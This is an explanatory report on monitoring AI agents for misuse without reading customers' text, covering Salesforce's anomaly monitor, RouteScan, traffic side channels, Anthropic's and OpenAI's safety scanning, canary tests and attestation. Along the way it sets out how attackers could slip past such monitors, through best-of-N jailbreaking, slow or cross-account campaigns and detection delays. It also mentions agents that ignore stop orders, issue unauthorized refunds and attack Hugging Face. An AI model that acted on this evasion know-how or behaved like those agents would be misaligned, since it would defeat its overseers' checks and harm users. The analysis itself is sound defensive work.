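| Opens Hale's test result out of curiosity | A type of file it rarely opens | Checking a disputed charge |
| Sends an insurer invented invoices | An ordinary number of files and e-mails | Sending real invoices |

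In the first three rows, the monitor at least raises an alarm, and someone can ask the clinic what happened. It would miss the invented invoices, because only their content is false.

### Salesforce's 30 alerts a day

Salesforce, which sells business software, lets customers build their own agents on its Agentforce platform. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (Rittinghouse and Huang, 2026), a talk at the [un]prompted security conference, describes how the company reduces 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts without reading any customer's prompts.

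A detailed summary of the talk, also titled *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, explains the method. The monitor covers 55,000 customer organisations and more than 12,000 agents active each day. Customers design these agents themselves, so Salesforce can't write one set of rules for normal behaviour. For each session, the monitor measures:

- how often the agent queries the database
- what share of the available data it reads
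- how rarely agents touch the columns it reads, and whether this agent has touched them before
- whether Salesforce's software marks those columns as personal or sensitive.

It compares these measurements with baselines for the user, the agent and the organisation. It expresses each departure in standard deviations and combines the results to decide how urgent the alert is. The agent's baseline is especially useful because an agent usually does a narrower range of things than a person.

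Combining the three baselines should reduce false alarms. If the measurements follow a bell curve, a harmless session has about a 2.3% chance of being more than 2 standard deviations above average on a given baseline. If the baselines were independent, the chance of exceeding that level on all three would be about 1 in 85,000. The actual chance is higher because they aren't independent. When the clinic closes its books for the year, the manager, the agent and the clinic will all behave unusually at once.

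Salesforce expects many false alarms during a new agent's first 14 days, while the monitor is still learning the agent's baseline. If an agent is built for theft, the monitor could learn theft as the agent's normal behaviour. The user's and organisation's baselines might still expose the agent if they cover a longer history with less harmful activity.

Simple measurements worked best. The team built a tool to score the complexity of database queries, expecting thieves to write complicated ones. They abandoned it because agents write the queries, so a query's complexity mostly reflects the agent's design. The team also chose a simple detection algorithm, which may have reduced accuracy, so that a language model could explain each alert in plain English.

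The system was still a pilot that worked in batches, with a delay of 12 to 24 hours. A thief could easily finish copying a database in that time. Salesforce planned to score sessions as they happen and to stop the most extreme ones automatically.

Fewer than 30 alerts a day is a manageable workload, but it doesn't show that the system detects harm well. Choosing 30 sessions at random would also produce 30 alerts. If 100 sessions a day were harmful, 30 correct alerts would catch only 30% of them. The number of alerts depends on the threshold, which the speakers recommended tuning to produce the desired volume. The summary gives no detection rate or count of missed cases. Salesforce was still scoring past alerts as right or wrong, and planned to have a team stage attacks before it let the system shut agents down.

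The design protects prompts, but customers have to trust Salesforce with a detailed record of their employees' work. Early logs recorded actions without identifying the user or agent responsible, so investigators couldn't tell a busy employee from a hijacked agent. Linking every action to a user and an agent solved that problem but made the log more personal. An entry showing that one employee's agent had opened a column of HIV results for the first time would be sensitive even if the log included none of the conversation.

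### A test that counted the misses

In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether misuse could be detected from even less information. They recorded agents' encrypted network traffic during 3,114 runs of 20 tasks, three of which involved cybersecurity misuse. They then trained 13 existing methods to recognise misuse from the size, direction and timing of packets, the small units in which networks carry data.

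All 13 methods were more than 90% accurate on 209 test runs. But only 20 of those runs were malicious, so a method that never raised an alarm would also have been 90% accurate. Seven of the methods caught fewer than half of the malicious runs, and the weakest caught 3. One of the best, Deep Fingerprinting, caught 17 of the 20 and raised 2 false alarms on the 189 harmless runs.

The best results are encouraging, but the methods were trained on other runs of the same tasks, and real attackers wouldn't provide such runs. Most methods performed poorly when malicious work resembled ordinary work. For example, one misuse task was to write attack code, which may produce much the same traffic as writing any other code.

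### Which parts of the model light up

Mixture-of-experts language models produce another kind of metadata that depends more directly on the prompt. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, has 24 layers of 32 experts and uses 4 experts per layer for each token. A prompt of 100 tokens produces 400 assignments in every layer, and their distribution among the 32 experts depends on the text.

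Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ROUTESCAN*, used this distribution to look for harmful requests. Their system, RouteScan, works as follows:

1. While the model processes the prompt, before it writes a reply, the provider counts the threads, or small units of work, that the graphics chip runs for each expert. In a check on one model, this count rose in proportion to the number of tokens the expert received.
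2. RouteScan divides each expert's count by the total for its layer, so that long and short prompts are comparable.
3. It adds four statistics per layer that describe how widely the work is spread. One is the effective number of experts, e^H, where H = −Σ *p* ln *p* and *p* is each expert's share of the work. Two experts with equal shares give a value of 2, while a 90–10 split gives only 1.4.
4. It keeps the measurements that consistently separate harmful prompts from harmless ones across several training datasets. A simple linear classifier turns these into a risk score.

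Lv and colleagues tested RouteScan with four open models on two types of graphics card. Each time, they trained it on several collections of harmful prompts and tested it on one it hadn't seen. Its AUC ranged from 0.92 to 0.999, where 1 is perfect. With a fixed threshold, it classified 85% to 98% of the prompts correctly.

These results are strong for a method that doesn't use the text, but they may not be strong enough for a large provider. If the scores followed bell curves with equal spread, that range of AUCs would mean catching between 4% and 68% of harmful prompts at a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000.

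Lv and colleagues made their harmless prompts by replacing the dangerous words in harmful prompts and keeping the rest. RouteScan therefore can't rely on sentence structure, but it could still score well on the test just by recognising dangerous subjects. The test didn't include prompts from people with a good reason to raise those subjects, such as a nurse asking about overdoses.

RouteScan also detected harmful requests that attackers had disguised to get past a model's safety training. Its AUC was at least 0.95 on two kinds of disguise that RouteScan had not been trained on. However, the harmless prompts were not disguised, so RouteScan may partly have detected the disguise itself.

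*Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) found "only modest separation" between the experts that harmful and harmless prompts activated in another model, Mixtral. It compared group averages over ten prompts, so it is weak evidence against RouteScan but still a reason to test each model separately.

### Can the text be recovered?

Lv and colleagues tried to reconstruct medical prompts, based on synthetic clinical notes, from the signal. The reconstructions bore little resemblance to the originals and contained none of their exact names, dates, ages or medical conditions. A language model checked 54 reconstructions for paraphrased leaks and found none, but with so few checks, the true leak rate could still be about 5%.

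Broader traits were harder to hide. An attacker could partly tell whether a prompt concerned cancer, with an AUC of 0.75 on types of medical scenario absent from its training data. Its most confident guesses were right only about half the time, while guessing "cancer" for every prompt would have been right 31% of the time. That is a weak signal about one person, but an insurer might still find it useful across thousands of people.

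Much of this protection comes from RouteScan adding up the counts over the whole prompt. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) studied the more detailed record of which experts handled each token. Their program used this record to recover 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages exactly. They estimate that the expert choices for one token contain at most 206 bits of information, while fewer than 18 bits are enough to distinguish between the model's roughly 201,000 possible tokens. They recommend treating such records as no less sensitive than the text.

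The total for a one-token prompt is the same as the detailed record, so very short prompts probably get little protection. Agents may create a similar problem because they often resend earlier steps with each new request. Someone with the raw counts for two successive requests could subtract the first set from the second to get the counts for just the newly added text. Lv and colleagues didn't test this attack.

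The same hardware signals can also expose user data. *MoEcho* (2025) used traces of activity in a model's experts to recover users' prompts and the model's replies. Whether the signals protect users therefore depends on how much detail leaves the provider's computers.

RouteScan is meant for an outside regulator, who would receive the counts but no text. The provider still handles every prompt, so users have to trust it as before. The regulator also has to trust the provider to report the counts honestly.

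### What encrypted traffic reveals

People outside the provider can collect metadata too. Many chatbots send a reply in small pieces as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words, but anyone watching the network can still see the timing and size of each piece, and the encrypted size is just the original size plus a constant. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an early attack that used the lengths of tokens to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's replies and infer the topic of 53%.

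In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could identify questions about one sensitive topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the size and timing of the replies.

Projections for a network with 10,000 ordinary conversations for every one about money laundering suggest that, for 17 of the 28 models, an eavesdropper could catch a fifth of the conversations about money laundering without any false alarms.

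The leak itself is well established, but that estimate of perfect precision is less certain. Even if a classifier had raised no false alarms on all 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false alarm rate could be as high as about 1 in 3,900. At that rate, only about 7% of the conversations it flagged on such a network would be about money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or also warn that the figures are projections.

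GPT-4o mini remained vulnerable even with three protections designed to reduce the leak. The scores below summarise the eavesdropper's precision across different thresholds, with 100% being perfect.

| Fix | How it works | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds text of random length to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batching | Sends five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
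| Packet injection | Adds fake pieces at random times, typically making traffic two to three times as large | 98.1% | 93.3% |

OpenAI and xAI adopted protections in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to make changes. According to Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a companion article, OpenAI and Microsoft add random text in a field called "obfuscation", and Mistral uses a similar field called "p". Microsoft considers the remaining risk on its own service too small to matter in practice, although an eavesdropper with more training data might do better.

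Agents may leak more information than chatbots because their tools produce distinctive pauses and bursts of traffic. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) identified which agent a person was using, and used a person's mix of agents to guess their occupation. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) identified models, types of prompt and the tasks that teams of agents were doing.

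| Study | What the attacker inferred | Accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Which of 50 agents | 86.7% | 2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Which of 5 kinds of activity | 94.1% | 20% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Simulated user's occupation, with three guesses among 12 groups | 73.9% | 25% |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | Which of 10 models | 97.7% | 10% |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | Which of 6 types of prompt | 76.7% | 17% |
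| Pouryousef and colleagues | Which of 10 types of team task | up to 90.7% | 10% |

Zhang and colleagues also tested 49 real people, using the agents each person preferred to guess their occupational group. They were correct 69.1% of the time, again with three guesses. Pouryousef and colleagues used small open models and only 60 different prompts, and their attacker knew all the possible answers in advance, so real traffic would be harder to classify.

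Duan and colleagues, by contrast, found that metadata from tool calls didn't help language models guess a user's traits. The results probably differ because Duan and colleagues asked general-purpose models to interpret the records, while the traffic attacks used classifiers trained on labelled examples. With enough training data, a classifier can extract information from metadata that looks meaningless to a person.

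A company that monitors its agents' traffic for misuse therefore has to consider what else it will learn. *Detecting Shadow AI* warns that inferring topics from traffic "comes uncomfortably close to the content" the monitor is supposed to avoid. Padding the traffic protects users from this inference, but probably also makes harmful agents harder to detect from the network. Padding doesn't affect a provider's own logs of tool calls.

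### What standard logs keep

OpenTelemetry's standard keeps only a short list of core information unless a developer opts in to recording text. According to OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, the list is the type of operation, the provider, the model requested, the model that answered, and the number of tokens in and out. If the developer opts in, the record can include the chat history, inputs and outputs, according to TrueFoundry's *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions*.

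The standard doesn't guarantee that a particular product leaves out the text. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* is still in "Development" status, and existing logging tools keep using their older version of the standard unless a developer chooses the new one. A buyer should check the product's settings.

Even the core information can be sensitive. McDonald and Bar Or cite research in which the number of tokens in a reply helped reveal the language of a translation or the category a model had chosen. If the clinic asked a model to sort test results and the model wrote longer replies for positive ones, someone could infer the results from the token counts.

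The core information is also not enough for a monitor like Salesforce's, which needs a record of who used the agent, how much data it read and which columns it opened. A company could add these details without keeping every value permanently. For example, it can update the average and standard deviation of the clinic's daily row counts by storing only the number of days counted, the average and the variance. The log could then show that September's task was 0.1 standard deviations above average and omit the "212 rows" that the clinic's accountant would recognise.

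## How do Anthropic and OpenAI scan conversations that their staff cannot read?

A program might detect the clinic's invented invoices, which metadata can't reveal, by comparing several weeks of the agent's text. But someone would have to store that text, and the provider can't do so under zero data retention (ZDR).

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI arrived at similar solutions to this problem. The customer keeps the text or the keys that decrypt it, a program scans the text for patterns across many requests, and the provider's staff learn of an alert without seeing the conversation that triggered it.

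### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its Mythos-class models and any later models with similar capabilities. The class includes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), which had to accept retention before they could use the new models. Nothing changed for consumer accounts, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

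Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. If each variation has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 300 works is about 95%. Anthropic already kept the results of its safety classifiers for zero data retention (ZDR) customers, so it could have counted the blocked attempts, but without the text it couldn't have seen that they were versions of the same prompt.

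By default, nobody at Anthropic could read the stored conversations. If an automated system flagged one, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the text after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it.

Many businesses accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the models, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Letting another company hold sensitive data meant notifying their own customers, changing contracts and meeting internal rules on storage. Some also handle privileged legal documents, unpublished financial information or drug-safety reports, and strict rules govern who may see these. The businesses were willing to have a person check suspicious activity but wanted that person to be one of their own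 employees.

Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* quotes an Anthropic report that predicted the rule would be unpopular and could hurt the business, especially if competitors didn't follow. OpenAI didn't follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which it designed so that it could continue to offer zero data retention.

On 1 September, Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it designed with more than 100 customers. Eight members of a group that represents the security chiefs of large US banks spent months on the details, such as who would hold the keys and when a person could look at the data. The announcement includes much praise from these customers, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points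 out that they were a self-selected group of large buyers.

EFS wasn't ready, so Anthropic offered eligible customers ordinary ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the public beta opened 12 weeks later, on 23 November. During that time, Anthropic accepted for some customers the kind of monitoring that its own announcement had called insufficient. It also exempted the latest version of its Opus model from the 30-day rule, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. The case for comparing requests over time is still strong, but Anthropic was evidently willing to forgo those comparisons temporarily to keep customers.

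### A request under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Suppose a thief signs in with the office manager's password and has the clinic's agent collect patients' bank details, a few at a time. Anthropic's customer here is the company that makes the bookkeeping product, and the clinic is that company's customer. If the bookkeeping company used EFS, the thief's requests would go through these steps:

1. The bookkeeping company's software sends each request to Claude. Anthropic's real-time checks on single requests still apply.
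2. The system writes an encrypted record to the bookkeeping company's own cloud storage and promptly deletes its temporary copies. The record can include the prompt, the response and the model's reasoning. The company has to keep it for 30 days.
3. A program scans a rolling window of these records, meaning that new ones enter as the oldest drop out. It looks for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials.
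4. If the program finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case. This gives the category of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts, but none of their text.
5. The bookkeeping company's security team collects the case from its storage or through an API, and can feed it into the software that it uses for other security alerts.
6. The team investigates and reports back to Anthropic.

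Who runs the scan depends on how the customer gets access to the model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) explains that Amazon and Google operate the safeguards for customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, and that all the data stays within the cloud company's environment. Microsoft's equivalent service, Foundry, wasn't yet part of the beta.

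Early accounts of EFS differ on who receives the alerts. In September, Help Net Security wrote that the signal goes to the customer and that nobody at Anthropic reads it. In November, Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that Anthropic also gets an alert but can't open the related data. Turow's version is probably right because it is later and more specific. It also fits Anthropic's announcement, in which the company promised that its employees won't need to review flagged activity but didn't say it would learn nothing about it.

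It is less clear whether customers can read the stored records. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic's documentation, that the records are in a protected format that the customer's own staff can't read directly. But Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts. Both could be true if the customer also keeps ordinary logs, because staff might be able to use the ID number in a Safety Case to find the same conversation there. A customer without such logs might have only a category of harm and an ID number, which wouldn't be enough to tell theft from legitimate work. A company should therefore find out how the ID lookup works before it relies on EFS.

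Abdullahi also reports that customers on Anthropic's own platform have seven calendar days to respond to a case. That seems reasonable for a slow fraud but very long for a break-in. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in July lasted three days, so a customer could have responded after such an attack was over and still met the deadline. The real-time checks would have to stop an attack like that, or a security team would have to work much faster than the deadline requires.

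### OpenAI's version

Private Safety Processing works similarly, although OpenAI has given fewer details. It scans text that stays on infrastructure the customer controls. In August, OpenAI was also developing an option to store the text on its own computers, encrypted with customer-controlled keys. OpenAI uses the term ZDR only for storage on the customer's side, which makes sense because with the other option OpenAI would be storing the text, even if its staff couldn't read it.

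The customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the activity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff don't see the text unless the customer chooses to share it, for example to explain legitimate work.

Such a short signal reveals very little of a conversation. If OpenAI used 16 categories and 4 levels of severity, an alert would distinguish only 64 possibilities, or 6 bits of information, while a page of text contains thousands of bits. But to act on an alert, OpenAI must also know which account it concerns. "Biological weapons, high severity" next to a drug company's name could be sensitive, particularly if the alert is wrong.

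OpenAI lists a somewhat broader set of risks than Anthropic. Besides attackers who probe its safeguards or coordinate several accounts, it mentions an agent that keeps acting after its user tells it to stop. Anthropic also intends EFS to catch agents that exceed their users' intentions, and Help Net Security gives the example of an agent that exploits software flaws to get into a database. Either system might detect the clinic's agent ignoring an order to stop. A small unauthorized refund from the agent to Hale may be too minor for a monitor aimed at serious harm.

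| | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Status in late November 2026 | Public beta for eligible customers | Part of a business offering called Private Intelligence |
| Where the text is | The customer's account at Amazon or Google | The customer's infrastructure, with storage at OpenAI as a planned option |
| How long it stays there | 30 days | Not announced |
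| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer |
| What scans it | Anthropic's software, which Amazon or Google runs on their own platforms | OpenAI's automated systems |
| How often | In "15-minute scans" | Not announced |
| What the customer receives | Category of harm, case status and transcript IDs | The full alert |
| What the provider receives | An alert and monitoring metadata, but no text | Category and severity |
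| What the customer does next | Investigates and reports back | Investigates, and may share text with OpenAI |

The companies differed more in August, when Anthropic still insisted on storing the text. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. With EFS, Anthropic has since adopted most of OpenAI's approach. The main remaining difference is that Anthropic expects a reply to each case, while OpenAI describes sharing information as the customer's choice.

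### How a program can read text under the customer's keys

A program has to read text to search it for signs of fraud. If the text is encrypted with the customer's keys, the customer has to let the scanning program use them.

Cloud companies usually handle this with a key management service, which stores keys and enforces rules about who may use them. A common arrangement works like this:

1. The system encrypts each stored record with a key of its own, called a data key.
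2. The key management service encrypts the data key with the customer's master key, which never leaves the service.
3. To scan a record, the program sends the encrypted data key to the service.
4. The service checks whether the customer's rules allow this program to use the master key. If they do, it returns the data key in usable form and logs the request.
5. The program decrypts the record in its own memory, scans it and discards the readable copy.

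Anthropic's and OpenAI's announcements don't go into this much detail, but this arrangement would give customers the controls that Anthropic describes. Customers could check the log to see each time a program used the master key, and could stop the scans by withdrawing permission.

A second layer of encryption could explain why a customer who holds the keys might still be unable to read the records. The system could encrypt each record first with a key available only to the scanning program, then again with the customer's key. Customer staff who removed the outer layer would see only encrypted text. The scanning program could remove the inner layer, but only after getting through the outer one under the customer's rules. Anthropic may do it differently, but this would be consistent with Exame's account.

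Such keys protect well against somebody who steals a disk or an employee who browses stored files. They protect less well against whoever controls the scanning program, which holds the readable text in its memory during every scan. OpenAI argues that its staff can't access the content because they have no copy of the keys, but that is true only if they also can't change the program or look into its memory. For now, customers mostly have to trust OpenAI on this, though it has begun testing a separate product, Private Inference, that uses special hardware to back up such a promise.

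### What "zero retention" means here

In both systems, "zero" refers to the text that the provider keeps. Under EFS, the customer's cloud account still holds 30 days of encrypted text. Gogia thinks ZDR has moved the burden of investigating to the customer.

An encrypted second copy adds little risk if the bookkeeping company already logged every conversation. But if it kept nothing, the details of Hale's HIV test, which would have disappeared from both companies' systems within minutes, now stay in storage for a month. During that time, a thief could try to steal them, and a court could demand them from the bookkeeping company.

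The "customer" in "customer-controlled" is the bookkeeping company, not the clinic or Hale. The company sets the access rules for that storage, and its security team receives the alerts. A large bank that builds its own agents is both the customer and the user, so it controls the storage of its own conversations. The clinic gains some protection from Anthropic's staff but still has to trust the bookkeeping company.

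The provider also keeps some information that isn't text. Under EFS, Anthropic receives an alert and monitoring metadata. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* therefore advises buyers to ask whether "zero retention" covers logs, metadata, telemetry and safety signals as well as prompts and responses.

### How much of a campaign one scan can see

In September, Help Net Security noted that Anthropic had neither given the length of its rolling window nor argued that detection needs 30 days in particular. The length matters because an attacker can spread the work over enough time that only a small part of it falls inside the window.

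The earlier example of a careful attacker, whose requests each looked only slightly suspicious, gives a sense of how much. Suppose this attacker sends 400 requests at a steady rate, and the monitor adds up the suspicion scores of those in the window. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 per scan, a single scan of a full window would catch the attacker this often:

| Time taken to send 400 requests | Detection rate with a 7-day window | Detection rate with a 30-day window |
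|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 21% | 99% |
| 60 days | 5% | 70% |
| 1 year | 0.2% | 2% |

These figures are optimistic because they again treat each score as independent. But they show that 30 days is much better than a week, and that neither works against someone willing to take a year. No length is completely safe, and although a longer window catches slower attackers, it requires storing more of everyone's text.

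The time between scans matters for fast attacks. Turow told Metz that the software would do occasional 15-minute scans, which could mean that a scan runs every 15 minutes or that each scan lasts 15 minutes. If a scan runs every 15 minutes, an attacker who makes three requests a second can send 2,700 before the next one. That delay would still be much shorter than the 12 to 24 hours in Salesforce's pilot. If each scan lasts 15 minutes, the time between scans is unknown.

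Storing records separately for each customer also makes it harder to detect an attack spread across several customers. Anthropic has seen attackers use credentials stolen from its business customers, and one attacker may hold credentials from several companies. If the attacker splits the 400 requests evenly among five customers over 30 days, each customer's storage holds only 80 of them. A scan of one customer's records then has about a 15% chance of raising the alarm. The chance that at least one of the five scans raises it is about 56%, compared with 99% for a single scan of all 400 requests.

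Anthropic and OpenAI stress the need to link activity across accounts, but they don't explain in their announcements whether a scan can combine records from different customers. Anthropic could notice that five customers had received the same kind of alert in one week, but it couldn't compare the conversations to see whether the same person was behind them.

### Exceptions and exclusions

OpenAI makes one exception to its rule that staff don't see customers' content. US law requires AI companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material. If OpenAI's systems flag an image as possible abuse material, the company keeps it for manual review and reporting, even if it came from a ZDR customer. The exception is hard to object to, but it means an employee may look at an innocent image flagged by mistake, such as a medical photograph of a child.

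Neither system covers consumer accounts. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that settings for ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans will not change, and that ZDR never applied to them. Anthropic likewise stores conversations on its Free, Pro and Max plans. Neither system would protect the patients' invoices if the clinic's office manager pasted them into a personal chatbot account.

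EFS also leaves out several features that agents use. According to Exame, it covers requests through Anthropic's Messages API, the standard way for a program to send prompts to Claude. Abdullahi lists the exclusions. Anthropic's own documentation from June, before EFS, gives the retention periods for the same features:

| How the clinic's agent might work | Does EFS cover this data? | How long Anthropic keeps it under the June terms |
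|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts through the Messages API and runs the matching script on the bookkeeping company's computers | Yes, the prompts and responses | Not applicable |
| Runs the matching script in a container on Anthropic's computers | No | Up to 30 days |
| Uploads `invoices_sept.csv` through the Files API | No | Until somebody deletes it |
| Sends all the invoices as one batch to process later | Not the results | 29 days |
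| Runs entirely as one of Anthropic's hosted agents | Not the session data | Until the customer deletes it |

Two agents could therefore do the same job for the clinic with very different privacy, depending on whose computers run the tools. The hosted version is easier to build but leaves the most data with Anthropic. A company that chooses EFS for privacy would need to check every feature its agent uses, because a single file upload could put the whole invoice list outside the arrangement.

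The clinic may not be able to benefit from EFS. Abdullahi reports that EFS excludes workspaces set up for HIPAA, the US law that protects health information, even though health-care companies were among the customers whose objections led to the system. If the bookkeeping company handles patients' records in such a workspace, it can't use EFS there during the beta. The exclusion may end after the beta, because Anthropic generally leaves beta features out of its HIPAA agreements.

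### No published detection rates

Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate, nor do reports on the November beta. In August, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had given few details of how its system worked, including how it would handle false alarms. In September, Diario TI's *Anthropic lanza EFS* said the effectiveness of Anthropic's system would need evaluation once it operated on a larger scale. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, but searches in November did not find one.

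The false alarm rate matters to customers because their own staff handle the alerts. Suppose a company has 5,000 user accounts, and each scan has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging any given account. With one scan a day, the company would get a false alarm every two days on average. With a scan every 15 minutes, it could get up to 48 a day, though many would repeat earlier alarms because successive scans cover nearly the same records.

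Anthropic could use customers' reports to estimate what share of its alerts are correct. If customers confirm 20 of 100 alerts, then 20% were correct, assuming the customers investigated properly and answered honestly. But the reports don't cover attacks that never triggered an alert, so Anthropic can't use them to work out what share of attacks it detects.

Privacy also makes classifiers' mistakes harder to fix. When Anthropic used Clio to check its classifiers, it found mistakes by examining what the conversations were about. Under EFS, its staff can't look at a falsely flagged conversation, and Anthropic has promised not to train classifiers on the data. It would have to learn from consumer conversations, artificial examples or whatever customers choose to tell it.

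Staged attacks would be a better way to measure detection. Testers could open their own accounts, run known campaigns at different speeds through the real system, and count how many it detects. Either company could publish the result without exposing any customer's conversations.

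## How can customers verify that only the scanning program sees their data?

Staged attacks can show whether a scanner works, but not whether anyone else is reading the text. A tester can check for other readers by planting canaries, the invented secrets that Mehta used to look for leaks in published summaries. The tester puts a unique web address or password in a prompt and waits to see whether anybody uses it.

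### Nearly two million baited prompts

Between July and November 2026, a team led by HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, sent nearly 2 million prompts containing secrets to AI services. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, each secret appeared in only one request to one provider, so any later use of it pointed to the route that had leaked it.

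A prompt often passes through several companies. A router forwards it to one of the companies that run the chosen model, and some marketplaces send it to the cheapest seller. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that Moore's team traced about 2,000 routes. One router was passing requests to a marketplace it hadn't disclosed, and several hundred routes ran through a system that nobody could identify. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells software for keeping secrets out of prompts, but other accounts of the study agree with his on the main findings.

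Intruders broke into at least three companies that host models, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The intruders stole about 200 keys to test accounts on Amazon's cloud service, tried some within hours, and used them for tens of thousands of requests. One host had rejected some of the stolen prompts before any model ran, so Moore concluded that the intruders were copying data as it entered the host's systems. Zero data retention doesn't prevent this kind of theft, because the data is copied before the host can delete it.

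The strongest evidence of a broken retention promise involves a Chinese AI company, which Moore later identified to Reuters as MiniMax. Its systems opened secret links from more than half of the requests sent to its models from July through October, including about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says* reports that the visits typically came two to three days after the prompts, and only when MiniMax's own cloud handled the prompts. The delay means that some system had kept at least the links.

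MiniMax replied that its security system had collected links from messages and opened some to check for threats. It said it hadn't kept full conversations and had deleted the stored links. These checks could explain most of the visits, but not how one link got into a Chinese workplace chat, where devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. BOL News' *Chinese AI firm MiniMax faces data security concerns* notes that MiniMax didn't address that incident.

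If MiniMax's explanation is right, most of the leak came from a safety scanner. The scanner stored parts of prompts and contacted outside websites, possibly without any employee reading a conversation. A customer who had asked for zero retention had no way of knowing this.

*Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* notes that the study doesn't show that every provider leaks. Moore advises companies to run models on their own computers or, if they can't, to deal directly with a major provider, so he apparently considers intermediaries the bigger risk.

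Canaries can prove that a route leaks, but they can't rule out a leak. If Moore's team had divided its prompts evenly, each route would have received about 1,000. The team would then have had a 96% chance of noticing a thief who used 1 in 300 of the planted secrets, but only a 63% chance of noticing one who used 1 in 1,000. The test also wouldn't detect a provider that stored every prompt but never used the secrets, or an employee who read about Hale's HIV test and told a friend.

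Even so, canaries are cheap and any customer can use them. OpenRouter, a large router, is adopting them to check where its requests actually go. According to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, it also removed three providers and took 125 endpoints (addresses that accept requests) off its zero-retention list until they pass validation. It delisted some of the 125 only as a precaution.

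### How attestation works

A canary can reveal that a promise was broken only after the data has leaked. Some providers are trying to give customers evidence beforehand by using a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer isolated by hardware and designed so that the machine's operator cannot read the data inside. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or a network. The essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* describes how a trusted execution environment is meant to also protect data while a program is working on it, even from a provider with full administrative control of the server.

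The isolation is useful only if the customer knows which program is inside. The hardware can supply this information through attestation, a signed statement about which program is running in the environment. Suppose an AI provider ran its safety scanner this way, and the bookkeeping company wanted to let the scanner read the clinic's records:

1. The provider publishes the scanner's fingerprint in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The fingerprint is a short number computed from the whole program. Changing even one character of the program gives a completely different number.
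2. A server loads the scanner into the trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts the memory that the scanner uses and computes the fingerprint of what it has loaded.
3. The scanner creates two linked keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt data, but only the private key can decrypt it, and the private key stays inside the environment.
4. The bookkeeping company's software sends the server a fresh random number.
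5. The processor signs a report containing the fingerprint, the public key, the random number and the version of its firmware, the built-in software that runs the chip. The chip's manufacturer provides a certificate confirming that the signature comes from a genuine chip.
6. The company's software checks the signature, the random number and the firmware version, and looks up the fingerprint in the public log.
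7. If everything matches, the software encrypts the clinic's records with the public key and sends them. Otherwise it sends nothing.

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) compares the environment to a vault that must provide proof that it is authentic and untampered before anyone unlocks private data inside it.

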